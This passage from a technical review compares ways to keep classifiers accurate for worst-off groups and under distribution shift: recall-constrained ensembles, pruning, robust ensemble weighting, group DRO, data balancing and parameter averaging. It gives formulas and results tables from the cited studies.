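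$$P\big(t \le W < \tfrac12\big) \;\ge\; P\big(\tfrac12 \le W \le 1-t\big)$$

for every $t$ from 0 up to one half. In other words, however close the votes under consideration, a correct majority must be at least as common as a wrong one. The vote's recall in that group is then at least the members' average recall, so it also meets the floor. The guarantee is weaker for constraints that limit the difference in recall between groups, because voting may help one group more than another.

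The researchers prove that competence holds if every member's recall is above 50% and the members' errors are independent. Independence is doubtful when members share an image network, because an image that is hard for one is likely to be hard for others, so they also checked competence directly on two datasets. No group with recall below 50% met the competence condition, and violations were much smaller in groups above 50%.

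The members must also meet the floor on new patients and not only on the held-back ones. If a group has $m$ patients with the disease in the validation data and $n$ in the test data, the recall to require on validation data is

$$p_{\min} = 0.5 + \tfrac12\, z \sqrt{\tfrac1m + \tfrac1n},$$

where $z$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence that test recall will exceed 50%. With 20 such patients in each set, a member needs a validation recall of 76%. With 100 in each, it needs 62%. The formula relies on a normal approximation that requires at least about 20 in each set, and it assumes that both sets come from the same source.

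The researchers scored each method by averaging the highest accuracy it reached at each recall floor from 50 to 100%. The table gives these scores, in per cent, for two collections of skin images. In Fitzpatrick17k the groups are skin types, and in HAM10000 they are age ranges.

| Method | Fitzpatrick17k | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, standard training | 51.3 | 65.7 |
| One model with the constraint | 65.6 | 67.9 |
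| 21 members without the constraint | 57.0 | 69.8 |
| 21 members with the constraint | 67.7 | 71.1 |

Adding the constraint to the ensemble gained 10.7 points on Fitzpatrick17k but only 1.3 on HAM10000. On Fitzpatrick17k, a single constrained model came within about two points of the full method, so most of the gain came from correcting the model, not from voting. The smallest group in that dataset has only 60 positive cases, so the test set, a quarter of the data, would hold about 15 of them, fewer than the approximation requires.

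Varying the number of members from 3 to 21 made no clear difference, and validation scores were too noisy to choose the number. Because the members share a network, 21 of them took about as long to classify an image as one model. The experiments are evidence that correcting members can protect known groups. They did not include an ensemble that excluded members below the floor, or images from a new source, so they don't show whether correction is better than exclusion or still works at a different hospital.

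### Pruning for the new conditions

Choosing a subset of an ensemble's members is called pruning. Qiao and Peng (2024), in *Ensemble Pruning for Out-of-distribution Generalization*, found that removing one particular model from a pool of ten could improve accuracy on unseen domains. Without labels from the new domain, it is difficult to know which model to remove.

Their method builds on an older one that uses only validation data. It starts with a table $P$ that has a row for each validation example and a column for each model, with a 1 where the model is wrong and a 0 where it is right. The matrix $G = P^\top P$ then counts errors. Its diagonal entry $G_{ii}$ is the number of mistakes that model $i$ makes, and $G_{ij}$ is the number that models $i$ and $j$ share. After rescaling these counts to give $\tilde G$, the method chooses $K$ models to minimise

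$$z^\top \tilde G z, \qquad \text{where } z_i = 1 \text{ if model } i \text{ stays and } 0 \text{ if it goes.}$$

A model can therefore improve an ensemble by being accurate or by making mistakes the other models don't make. A developer using this rule to choose two of the three hospital models would pick B and C based on the images from Hospital 4, but A and C based on those from Hospital 1. Because the choice depends on the data used to make it, a subset that suits familiar data may be a poor choice for new data.

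Qiao and Peng therefore add a second term, computed on unlabelled inputs from the new domain:

$$\min_z \; z^\top \tilde G z + \lambda\, z^\top S z, \qquad S_{ij} = e^{-D_{ij}^2/2}.$$

Here $D_{ij}$ measures how differently two models process the new inputs. For each model, the method uses a quantity based on Fisher information to estimate how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to small changes in each parameter. $D_{ij}$ is the distance between the two models' estimates. Similar models have an $S_{ij}$ close to 1, so the method penalises keeping both.

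Choosing 10 models from 20 means comparing 184,756 subsets, and the number grows rapidly with the size of the pool. The researchers therefore let each $z_i$ take any value between 0 and 1 and replace the products $z_i z_j$ with the entries of a matrix, which turns the task into a semidefinite programme, a standard type of problem. They solve it and keep the models with the $K$ largest values on the matrix's diagonal. On two datasets, the result was within 0.1 points of that from an exhaustive search.

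The next table shows average accuracy (%) on unseen domains. The greedy method takes models in order of validation accuracy and keeps each one only if it improves the ensemble's validation accuracy. The third type of ensemble starts from models trained on various other tasks.

| Ensemble | Dataset | All models | Greedy | Pruned to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged predictions | VLCS | 78.7 | 78.9 | 79.5 |
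| Averaged predictions | TerraIncognita | 49.4 | 48.8 | 50.5 |
| Averaged parameters | VLCS | 79.3 | 79.2 | 79.9 |
| Averaged parameters | TerraIncognita | 51.3 | 50.4 | 52.1 |
| Averaged parameters, varied tasks | VLCS | 78.5 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Averaged parameters, varied tasks | TerraIncognita | 51.8 | 49.2 | 51.7 |

The new method beat keeping every model by 0.6 to 1.1 points in five of the six comparisons and lost by 0.1 in the other. These are small gains from three trials, and results for single camera locations often varied by a point or more between trials.

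The greedy column, where members were chosen by their accuracy on familiar data, is more directly relevant to screening. This did worse than keeping every model in all the TerraIncognita comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.6 points. The best of five older pruning methods gained 0.2 points over keeping every model on TerraIncognita, and all five did worse than keeping every model on VLCS. The new method's advantage on TerraIncognita came from its similarity term, and its accuracy term didn't help there.

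Pruning also did not help at every camera location. At the one with the highest accuracy, where the shift was probably mildest, the ensemble did best with all 20 models. At the other three, accuracy rose and then fell as models were added. The researchers kept half the models throughout and acknowledge that they have no theory for choosing the number. The method also needs a batch of inputs from the new conditions, so a developer cannot use it to prepare an ensemble for a hospital that has not yet sent any images.

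### A search through 10,000 scores

If accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to which ensemble members to keep, another score computed on the same data might be better. In *Ensemble Pruning for OOD Generalization*, Merrill tested more than 10,000 such scores on four datasets of survey and medical records. The tasks were to predict voting, high blood pressure, diabetes and hospital readmission, and the new data came from people who differed in region, weight range, ethnicity or type of admission.

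For each dataset, Merrill trained 10,000 decision trees and drew 10,000 random ensembles of 100 trees each. Merrill scored the ensembles on accuracy, disagreement between trees, performance on difficult or unusual examples, and resistance to added noise, and also computed many of these scores within clusters of similar examples. Merrill then compared each score's ranking of the ensembles with their ranking by AUROC on the new data.

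Averaged over the four datasets, the score that was best by one measure had 12% of the true top 25 ensembles, or three of them, in its own top 25. A random ranking would have a quarter of one per cent. But the score's correlation with performance on the new data was only 0.03, and the true top 25 ranked, on average, at its 49th percentile. The 88% of top ensembles it missed therefore ranked at about the 42nd percentile, slightly worse than chance. None of the other scores that Merrill lists individually had a correlation above 0.2.

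The score is the standard deviation of an ensemble's losses on ten clusters of examples, with extra weight on examples that many trees get wrong. Merrill favours the ensembles with the highest scores, which is surprising because this rewards uneven performance, whereas mean minus standard deviation penalises it. One possible explanation is that ensembles with more confident predictions also have more variable losses, since measures of confidence did relatively well by another of Merrill's criteria.

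Merrill selected the scores using the same new-data results that the scores were supposed to predict. A random ranking would almost never reach a 12% overlap, even in 10,000 attempts, so the best score probably reflected a real pattern in these datasets. However, a search this large will favour scores that happen to suit the four shifts studied. Merrill would have had to choose a score on some datasets and test it on others to find out whether it works elsewhere. Zaveri's selection rules failed that test.

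Merrill then used a search algorithm to build 100-tree ensembles that did well on selected scores or pairs of scores. The final results do not clearly identify an ensemble built with the score that had the 12% overlap. For the seven scores and pairs listed, the chosen ensemble beat the whole pool in 10 of 28 comparisons. Six of those wins were on the blood pressure data, and none were on the diabetes data. XGBoost and CatBoost, a similar program, beat every listed ensemble on all four datasets.

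The ensembles chosen by validation AUROC show how such a search can overfit. On hospital readmission, the chosen ensemble did better than the whole pool on familiar data (AUROC 0.784 compared with 0.675) but worse on the new data (0.642 compared with 0.661). Most of the ensembles built with Merrill's scores did better than those chosen by validation AUROC, but the whole pool was harder to beat.

### Giving weak members less weight

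A developer can also keep every member and adjust how much each one counts. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* chooses these weights to limit how quickly performance worsens as the mix of classes changes. Write $R(w,q)$ for the ensemble's loss with weights $w$ when the classes occur in proportions $q$, and $q_0$ for their proportions in the familiar data. The developer sets a target loss $\tau$ that would be acceptable on the familiar mix. The ensemble's fragility is then the smallest $\kappa$ for which

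$$R(w,q) \;\le\; \tau + \kappa\, D(q, q_0) \qquad \text{for every mix } q,$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two mixes are the same and grows as they move apart. The method looks for the weights with the lowest fragility. It repeatedly finds the mix that is most damaging for the current weights, in which classes with a high loss become more common, and adjusts the weights to do better on it.

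This bound is tight near the familiar mix and loosens with distance from it, whereas a worst-group rule uses only the most extreme mix. A higher $\tau$ means a greater loss on familiar data but a slower decline as the mix changes.

The researchers combined eight language models and compared their own weighting method with three simple schemes and five optimised ones, including an adaptation of Group DRO. In SST-5 the models rate the sentiment of film reviews, and in TREC they sort questions by type. The table gives the percentage accuracy of some of the ensembles and two of their members, on the usual mix of classes and on the hardest class alone.

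| Method | SST-5, usual mix | SST-5, hardest class | TREC, usual mix | TREC, hardest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 52.1 | 25.1 | 77.6 | 61.7 |
| Lowest average loss | 52.9 | 28.3 | 78.5 | 67.1 |
| Group DRO weights | 50.0 | 32.5 | 77.5 | 69.9 |
| Lowest fragility | 48.0 | 36.3 | 77.6 | 72.0 |
| Mistral-7B alone | 39.4 | 35.3 | 62.0 | 38.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B alone | 48.8 | 35.2 | 70.6 | 70.0 |

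The lowest-fragility weights did best on the hardest class in both datasets. On SST-5, they scored almost five points lower on the usual mix of classes than weights that minimised average loss, and they took the lead only after the hardest class had replaced about 45% of that mix. On TREC, they scored less than one point lower on the usual mix.

Screening models by overall accuracy can remove one that does well on the hardest class. On SST-5, Mistral-7B was the weakest of the eight models overall but the best single model on the hardest class, so a minimum overall accuracy could have excluded it. A minimum accuracy for each class would have been more likely to keep it. On TREC, Mistral-7B was weak both overall and on the hardest class, so a developer would have had less reason to keep it.

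The researchers also changed which models were in the pool and averaged accuracy over the whole range of shifts. Removing one model at a time lowered average accuracy from 40.3% to 39.4% on SST-5 and from 74.1% to 73.7% on TREC. Adding three weak models changed it by no more than 0.1 percentage points. There seems to be little need, therefore, to exclude weak models first when labelled data are available to set the weights.

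The lowest-fragility ensemble sometimes had only a small advantage over a well-chosen single model. On SST-5, GPT-OSS-20B alone was slightly better than the ensemble on the usual mix and only 1.1 points worse on the hardest class. The ensemble's gain was clearer on TREC. On CivilComments, a set of online comments grouped by the people they mention, the ensemble's worst-group accuracy was 59.7%, against 57.7% for Group DRO weights. The best single model reached 58.6%, more than any of the other optimised weightings, but a developer would have had to pick it without seeing the test results.

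The comparison may also favour the new method, because the researchers set $\tau$ separately for each dataset but left the competing methods at fixed settings. The tests on SST-5 and TREC changed only the proportions of known classes, which is the kind of shift the method assumes. On HuffPost, where the models classified headlines from later years, the new method's worst-year accuracy was 77.2%, only 0.2 points higher than the next best method's.

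### Equally accurate for different reasons

Screening reduces diversity less if the developer deliberately picks models that work in different ways from those that pass. Zuin and Veloso (2025) do this in *A 6 or a 9?*. They call the result a Rashomon ensemble, after the statisticians' term for when many different models explain the same data about equally well.

They train many decision trees on random subsets of the features and keep those whose loss is within a set margin of a reference model's, which sets a floor on overall performance. They use a method called SHAP to calculate how much each feature contributes to each remaining tree's predictions. They group trees that rely on similar features, take one representative from each group, and add features to it as long as it stays within its group. The ensemble combines these representatives.

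The ensemble had the highest AUROC on three of nine public datasets and tied for the highest on a fourth, with 100,000 trees sampled for each dataset. Its largest lead was in predicting faults in lorries, where it scored 0.911 against 0.888. It did much worse than the best alternative on three datasets, including one on speed dating (0.632 against 0.801). On two of those three, fewer than 0.5% of the trees passed the performance threshold, which left few distinct explanations to choose from. A threshold can therefore be too strict for this approach even when hundreds of models pass it.

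To test whether the grouping mattered, Zuin and Veloso built thousands of ensembles by picking trees at random, either one from each group or from all the trees that had passed. Ensembles that ignored the groups performed significantly worse than the original ensemble, while those that drew from each group came closer to its performance. This supports choosing members that reach their predictions in different ways, but the result comes from a single dataset.

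The evidence on new conditions is weaker. The researchers added random noise to the features or shuffled their values, and report that the Rashomon ensemble did best in most cases, but they show these results as plots without the underlying figures. Their method also uses added noise to find members that respond differently, so the noise test resembles the conditions it used to choose them. Data from a new hospital or region could differ in ways that random noise does not imitate.

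## Can regularisation or robust training replace selection?

Robust training can produce classifiers that no selection rule would find among ordinarily trained candidates, but selection is still necessary. Group DRO, its best-known form, needs the right amount of regularisation in large networks, and developers usually find that amount by comparing worst-group accuracy on validation data. Averaging the parameters of several models reduces the need to choose among them, but only works if the models are closely related.

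### How group DRO works

Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. If $\ell_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on group $g$ of a model with parameters $\theta$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_g \ell_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g\,\ell_g(\theta),$$

where the weights $q_g$ are at least zero and add up to one. The two sides are equal because the most damaging mixture puts all its weight on the worst group, as in the guarantee for worst-group selection.

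Training on only the worst group at each step can be unstable. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore change the weights gradually. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on that example and $\eta$ is a step size.
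3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, in proportion to the group's weight.

Suppose the four hospitals start with equal weights, have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and $\eta$ is 0.5. If the algorithm draws each hospital once per round and the losses stay the same, Hospital 4's weight rises from 25% to 32% after one round and 65% after five. Hospital 1's weight falls to 9% after five rounds. Training then concentrates on Hospital 4 until its loss is no longer the highest. The algorithm takes less than 5% more time than standard training for the same number of passes through the data, but it requires a group label on every training example.

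### Why it fails when a network fits every example

Large networks can often fit all their training examples almost perfectly. If the training loss is 0.001 at every hospital, group DRO has no worst group left to correct. The group weights hardly change, because $e^{0.0005}$ is almost exactly one, and the network's parameters hardly change either. New images from Hospital 4 may still have a high loss, but group DRO uses only the training loss.

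Sagawa and colleagues found that models trained on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI could fit every training group almost perfectly but still do badly on the worst group in test data. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading cue for contradiction. With default settings, standard training reached at least 99.9% accuracy on the worst training group in all three datasets. On test data, average accuracy was 97.3% for Waterbirds, 94.8% for CelebA and 82.5% for MultiNLI, but worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%. Group DRO did about as badly on the worst group.

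Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved a stronger result for linear models with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Any method that gives training examples different weights, even weights that change during training, ends at the same parameters as standard training if it starts from the same point and the training loss goes to zero.

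The reason is that each update adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. Suppose a model with three parameters is trained on two examples, one involving only the first parameter and the other only the second. Training sets those two parameters to fit the examples and never changes the third. Weighting one example more heavily makes the model fit it sooner but doesn't change the final parameters.

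The proof extends approximately to very wide networks, provided, among other conditions, that the learning rate is small and the weights settle at positive values. Regularisation can change the result, but only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. *Contextures* (2025) adds that the result holds for other common ways of updating the parameters, as long as the training loss goes to zero.

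### What stronger regularisation restored

Sagawa and colleagues made group DRO work by preventing the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. They increased weight decay from its default of 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. In separate experiments, they cut the number of passes through the training data from the default of 300 to one on Waterbirds, from 50 to one on CelebA, and from 20 to three on MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

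| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, default settings | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Standard, strong weight decay | 21.3 | 37.8 | no gain |
| Group DRO, strong weight decay | 84.6 | 86.7 | no gain |
| Standard, stopped early | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

The paper reports improvements of 10 to 40 points. Average accuracy stayed high, falling by 1 to 3 points when training stopped early.

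Regularisation alone made standard training worse on both image datasets. When a network can't fit every example, standard training loses accuracy on small groups. With strong weight decay on Waterbirds, standard training classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Comparing the two methods at the same weight decay therefore exaggerates the benefit of group DRO. On Waterbirds, its advantage in worst-group test accuracy is 63 points in that comparison, but only 25 points over standard training at its default settings.

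Small groups can still have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. On Waterbirds, this gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. The researchers corrected for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is its number of training examples. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group (56 images) and 0.03 for the largest (about 3,500), so training gives more weight to the smallest group. Worst-group accuracy rose by another 5.9 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA. With $C = 4$, the correction was too strong and harmed the larger groups.

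The training groups did not have to match the test groups exactly. On CelebA, the researchers replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO trained on these groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when trained on the correct groups and 37.8% for standard training.

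### Part of the gain comes from selection

These results depended on validation data with group labels. When Sagawa and colleagues compared methods over a range of weight-decay strengths, they stopped training each model at the point where its worst-group validation accuracy was highest. They also chose $C$ by validation accuracy.

The researchers had an unusually good validation set for tuning on Waterbirds because they built the images themselves and could place half of the waterbirds on land, compared with only 5% in the training set. Their validation set of 1,200 images therefore has about 140 waterbirds on land instead of 14. For a model with 85% accuracy on this group, the standard error of that accuracy falls from 9.5 percentage points to 3. The researchers warn that tuning would probably be harder and noisier with a validation set as unbalanced as the training data.

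*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on how much each part contributes. It compares group DRO with much simpler methods on the same three datasets and on CivilComments, a dataset for recognising toxic comments. The simpler methods included reweighting, which draws examples from each class or group equally often, and subsampling, which discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. The study tried 50 random settings for each method and dataset, with five runs per setting.

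The next table shows worst-group test accuracy, in per cent, averaged over the four datasets. The last column gives results for worst-group selection with only weak weight decay and no early stopping allowed.

| Training | Chosen by average accuracy | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by worst group, weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.9 | 73.5 | 64.1 |
| Classes reweighted | 63.1 | 76.2 | 69.7 |
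| Groups reweighted | 61.2 | 78.4 | 66.4 |
| Groups subsampled | 68.4 | 78.8 | 77.3 |
| Group DRO | 65.6 | 80.5 | 70.2 |

Selecting by worst-group accuracy instead of average accuracy raised the accuracy of standard training by 15.6 points. Switching from standard training to group DRO with the same selection rule raised it by 7 or 8 points, depending on the rule. Standard training with worst-group selection beat group DRO with average selection by almost eight points. It also beat group DRO when the developer could not use strong regularisation. A study that tuned group DRO by worst-group accuracy and standard training by average accuracy would report a gain of 22.6 points, more than two thirds of which could come from selection.

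On Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% worst-group accuracy with standard training, compared with 60.0% in the earlier study's default setup. Both used the same training objective, but Idrissi and colleagues searched many settings and stopping points and chose among them by worst-group accuracy.

They conclude that group labels matter most in the validation set. If a developer has these labels only there, the best method in the table is reweighting the classes, which scores 4.3 points below group DRO. If the validation set has no group labels either and the developer selects by average accuracy, the score falls another 13 points. The drop might be smaller with a better selection criterion, since Yang and colleagues found that worst-class accuracy recovered most of the benefit of group labels on similar datasets.

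Subsampling cuts each of the four Waterbirds groups to 56 images, the size of the smallest, which shrinks the training set from 4,795 images to 224. Yet its worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 87.1% for group DRO. Subsampling was also about seven times faster than group DRO. It depends much less on regularisation than reweighting does, because it removes examples that the model would otherwise have to fit. MultiNLI was the exception, with 78.0% for group DRO and 68.9% for subsampling. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the cue there affects only a small part of the data, so full balancing hurts accuracy more than it helps.

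Robust training can also make selection easier. On CelebA, the five best settings ranged from 75.4% to 80.8% for standard training and from 86.7% to 87.4% for group DRO. A developer who picked the fifth-best setting instead of the best would lose less with group DRO. The ranges differed little on MultiNLI, and group DRO had the wider range on CivilComments.

All these tests used known groups. For new conditions, Zhai and colleagues cite comparisons on real-world applications in which reweighting and robust training usually did no better than standard training. Even for known groups, boosted trees often matched or beat robustly trained networks on tabular data.

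### When no candidate is good enough

Selection can only pick from what training produced. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, show how limiting this can be. They trained simple linear classifiers on CivilComments, using word counts as input, and compared several robust objectives. One of them, which they call LV-Empirical, mixes the average loss with the largest loss on any single example:

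$$(1-\varepsilon)\cdot \text{average loss} \;+\; \varepsilon\cdot \text{largest loss}.$$

The researchers tried 21 values of $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 and kept the one with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. The table shows test accuracy in per cent. The last method replaces the average loss in the formula with the group DRO objective.

| Training | Mean accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
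|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.1 | 2.2 |
| Average and largest loss | 89.9 | 18.5 |
| CVaR | 83.5 | 23.0 |
| Group DRO | 77.0 | 45.6 |
| Group DRO and largest loss | 82.8 | 51.6 |

The classifier that worst-group selection chose had the highest mean accuracy in the table, but it still misclassified more than 80% of its worst group. None of the 21 settings seems to have produced a good alternative. The largest loss on a single example is a poor measure of how well a classifier does on a group, for the same reason that the worst 20% of examples is not a group. If the developer had pooled the models from all five methods, worst-group selection would probably have picked the last one.

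The result may make selection look slightly weaker than it is. The researchers chose $\varepsilon$ by worst-group accuracy, but stopped each run where the mean validation loss was lowest. Choosing the stopping point by worst-group accuracy too might have found a better model. The simple inputs probably also lowered accuracy. On the same dataset, Idrissi and colleagues reached 61.3% worst-group accuracy with standard training of a large pretrained language model, choosing both the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy.

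The comparison between the last two methods also mixes the effects of training and selection. Adding the largest loss to group DRO gained six points, but it also gave the developer another setting to tune by worst-group accuracy.

Better training can help without worst-group selection. *Rank2Replace* (Feng, Liao and Lin, 2026) divides each image into regions and uses a vision-language model to rank them by relevance to the task. During training, it keeps the features of the top region, replaces the rest with features from another image, and leaves the label unchanged. The background then no longer predicts the label, so the classifier is less likely to rely on it.

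In one study, a new method raised worst-group accuracy, averaged over four image datasets, from 47.8% with standard training to 65.3%, without group labels. Adding group DRO raised it to 68.0%, and adding invariant risk minimisation raised it to 72.7%. Settings were chosen by a mixture of balanced accuracy and F1, a score that combines precision and recall. In a search over nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay, no version of group DRO on its own matched the new method.

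The gain depends on whether the vision-language model can separate the evidence from the cue. On CelebA, the new method reached 60.9%, while refitting a model on balanced data reached 84.1%.

### Averaging parameters instead of predictions

Averaging the parameters of several models lies between regularisation and ensembling, because it combines them into one network. Methods such as SWAD average points along a single training run, while model soups average models fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained network. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) describes the usual explanation, that averaging moves the model to a flatter region, where small changes in the parameters barely affect the loss. Its loss should then rise less when new data shift the loss surface slightly.

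Averaging parameters works only if the models are similar. For example, suppose a network with two hidden units computes $\max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$, which always equals $x$. Swapping the two units reorders the parameters without changing the output. Averaging the parameters of the original and swapped networks makes them all zero, so the averaged network always outputs zero.

According to *On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025), averaging models' parameters typically does not reduce accuracy much when the models share part of their training path. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that averaging the parameters of separately pretrained language models gave almost random results on standard tests. When the models had continued training from a shared pretrained model, averaging did slightly better than an ensemble. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural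 Networks?* (2026), averaging the parameters of an ensemble's members gave worse results than a single member.

Averaging a model's parameters over a training run can make the choice of stopping point less important. In *PEER pressure*, Cho, Hwang and Lee (2025) trained image classifiers on artificially altered images from one domain and found that accuracy on other domains fluctuated during training. Averaging greatly reduced the fluctuations, but on its own improved accuracy only a little. They therefore combined it with regularisation by training a second copy of the model on the altered images, penalising it when its features differed from the main model's, and regularly averaging its parameters into the main model.

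*Model soups need only one ingredient* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026) allows a direct comparison between averaging models from separate runs and selecting among them. It uses an existing pool of 70 image classifiers, all fine-tuned on ImageNet from the same pretrained network but with different settings. The table gives percentage accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images and average percentage accuracy over five sets of shifted images, such as sketches and objects in unusual positions.

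| Model | Ordinary images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network | 75.4 | 46.2 |
| Best on ordinary images | 80.4 | 48.0 |
| Best on shifted images (oracle) | 78.1 | 50.7 |
| Average of all 70 | 79.9 | 51.4 |
| Greedy average | 81.0 | 50.7 |

Averaging all 70 models scored 3.4 points higher on shifted images than the single model that was most accurate on ordinary images, and slightly higher than the oracle's choice. Averaging needs no extra training if the developer has already trained the models while searching for good settings. The table does not include worst-group selection, so it does not show whether that rule would have found a model as good as the average.

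Greedy averaging reintroduces selection. As *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) notes, it adds models in order of validation accuracy and leaves out any that would lower the averaged model's validation accuracy. In this pool, it was 1.1 points more accurate than averaging every model on ordinary images, but 0.7 points less accurate on shifted ones. Screening models on familiar data led to a similar loss on shifted data in some of the ensembles in the previous section.

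Even within this pool, averaging did not always help. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues merged all 2,415 pairs of models, using a method that gives more weight to changes the two models agree on. A substantial fraction of the merged models did worse than the better member of the pair on both ordinary and shifted images. Pairs did well when fine-tuning had changed their parameters in similar directions.

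A developer with only one fine-tuned model can average it with the pretrained network it started from, as in CLIP WiSE-FT, the model that did best in the satellite test. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues propose a version that scales down different parts of the fine-tuning changes by different amounts. Applied to the model that was best on ordinary images, their method raised accuracy on shifted images from 48.0% to 48.9% and barely changed accuracy on ordinary images. That increase is less than a third of the gain from averaging all 70 models.

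### Comparing the routes at equal cost

No published study seems to compare worst-group selection, ensembling and regularised or robust training on the same candidate pool with equal compute. The nearest is *High-Rate Mixout* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025), which leaves out worst-group selection. Mixout regularises a pretrained network by temporarily resetting a random share of its parameters to their pretrained values at each training step, which keeps the network close to its pretrained state. The researchers reset 80% or 90% of the parameters, depending on the network.

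They compared this with standard training and with two ways of combining 18 models. The table shows average accuracy (%) on unseen domains in five datasets, and the same average without TerraIncognita. ResNet-50 and ViT-S/16 are network designs. Compute is relative to one standard training run or one network's prediction.

| Method | Training cost | Prediction cost | ResNet-50 | Without TerraIncognita | ViT-S/16 | Without TerraIncognita |
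|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1 | 1 | 67.8 | 71.6 | 65.4 | 71.1 |
| Ensemble of 18 | 18 | 18 | 68.8 | 72.5 | 67.0 | 72.8 |
| Average parameters of 18 | 18 | 1 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 67.1 | 72.6 |
| High-rate Mixout | 0.7 | 1 | 69.1 | 71.8 | 66.3 | 71.5 |

With ResNet-50, a single model regularised with Mixout matched combinations of 18 models, using about a twenty-fifth of the training compute. But this was because of one dataset, TerraIncognita, where Mixout reached 58.4% accuracy, compared with 52.6% for standard training and 54.1% for the ensemble. On the other four datasets, Mixout gained only 0.2 to 0.4 points over standard training, while combining models gained 0.7 to 1.6.

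Regularisation can also be combined with parameter averaging, but averaging then adds less than it does to standard training. With ResNet-50 on the Office-Home dataset, averaging parameters over the training run added 1.2 points to standard training but only 0.5 to Mixout. With the ViT, it added 0.8 points to standard training but lowered Mixout's score by 0.2.

By the compute figures in the table, a developer could train about 25 Mixout models instead of 18 standard ones and choose among them or average them, which the study did not try. But the 18 models came from a search for good settings, so a developer who needs such a search anyway would use little extra compute to combine them. Mixout also needs tuning. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues support their high reset rates with accuracy on unseen Office-Home domains, a measurement a developer would not have. With ResNet-50, accuracy dropped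 sharply when the reset rate rose from 80% to 90%, so a developer would still need a good selection rule to set the rate.
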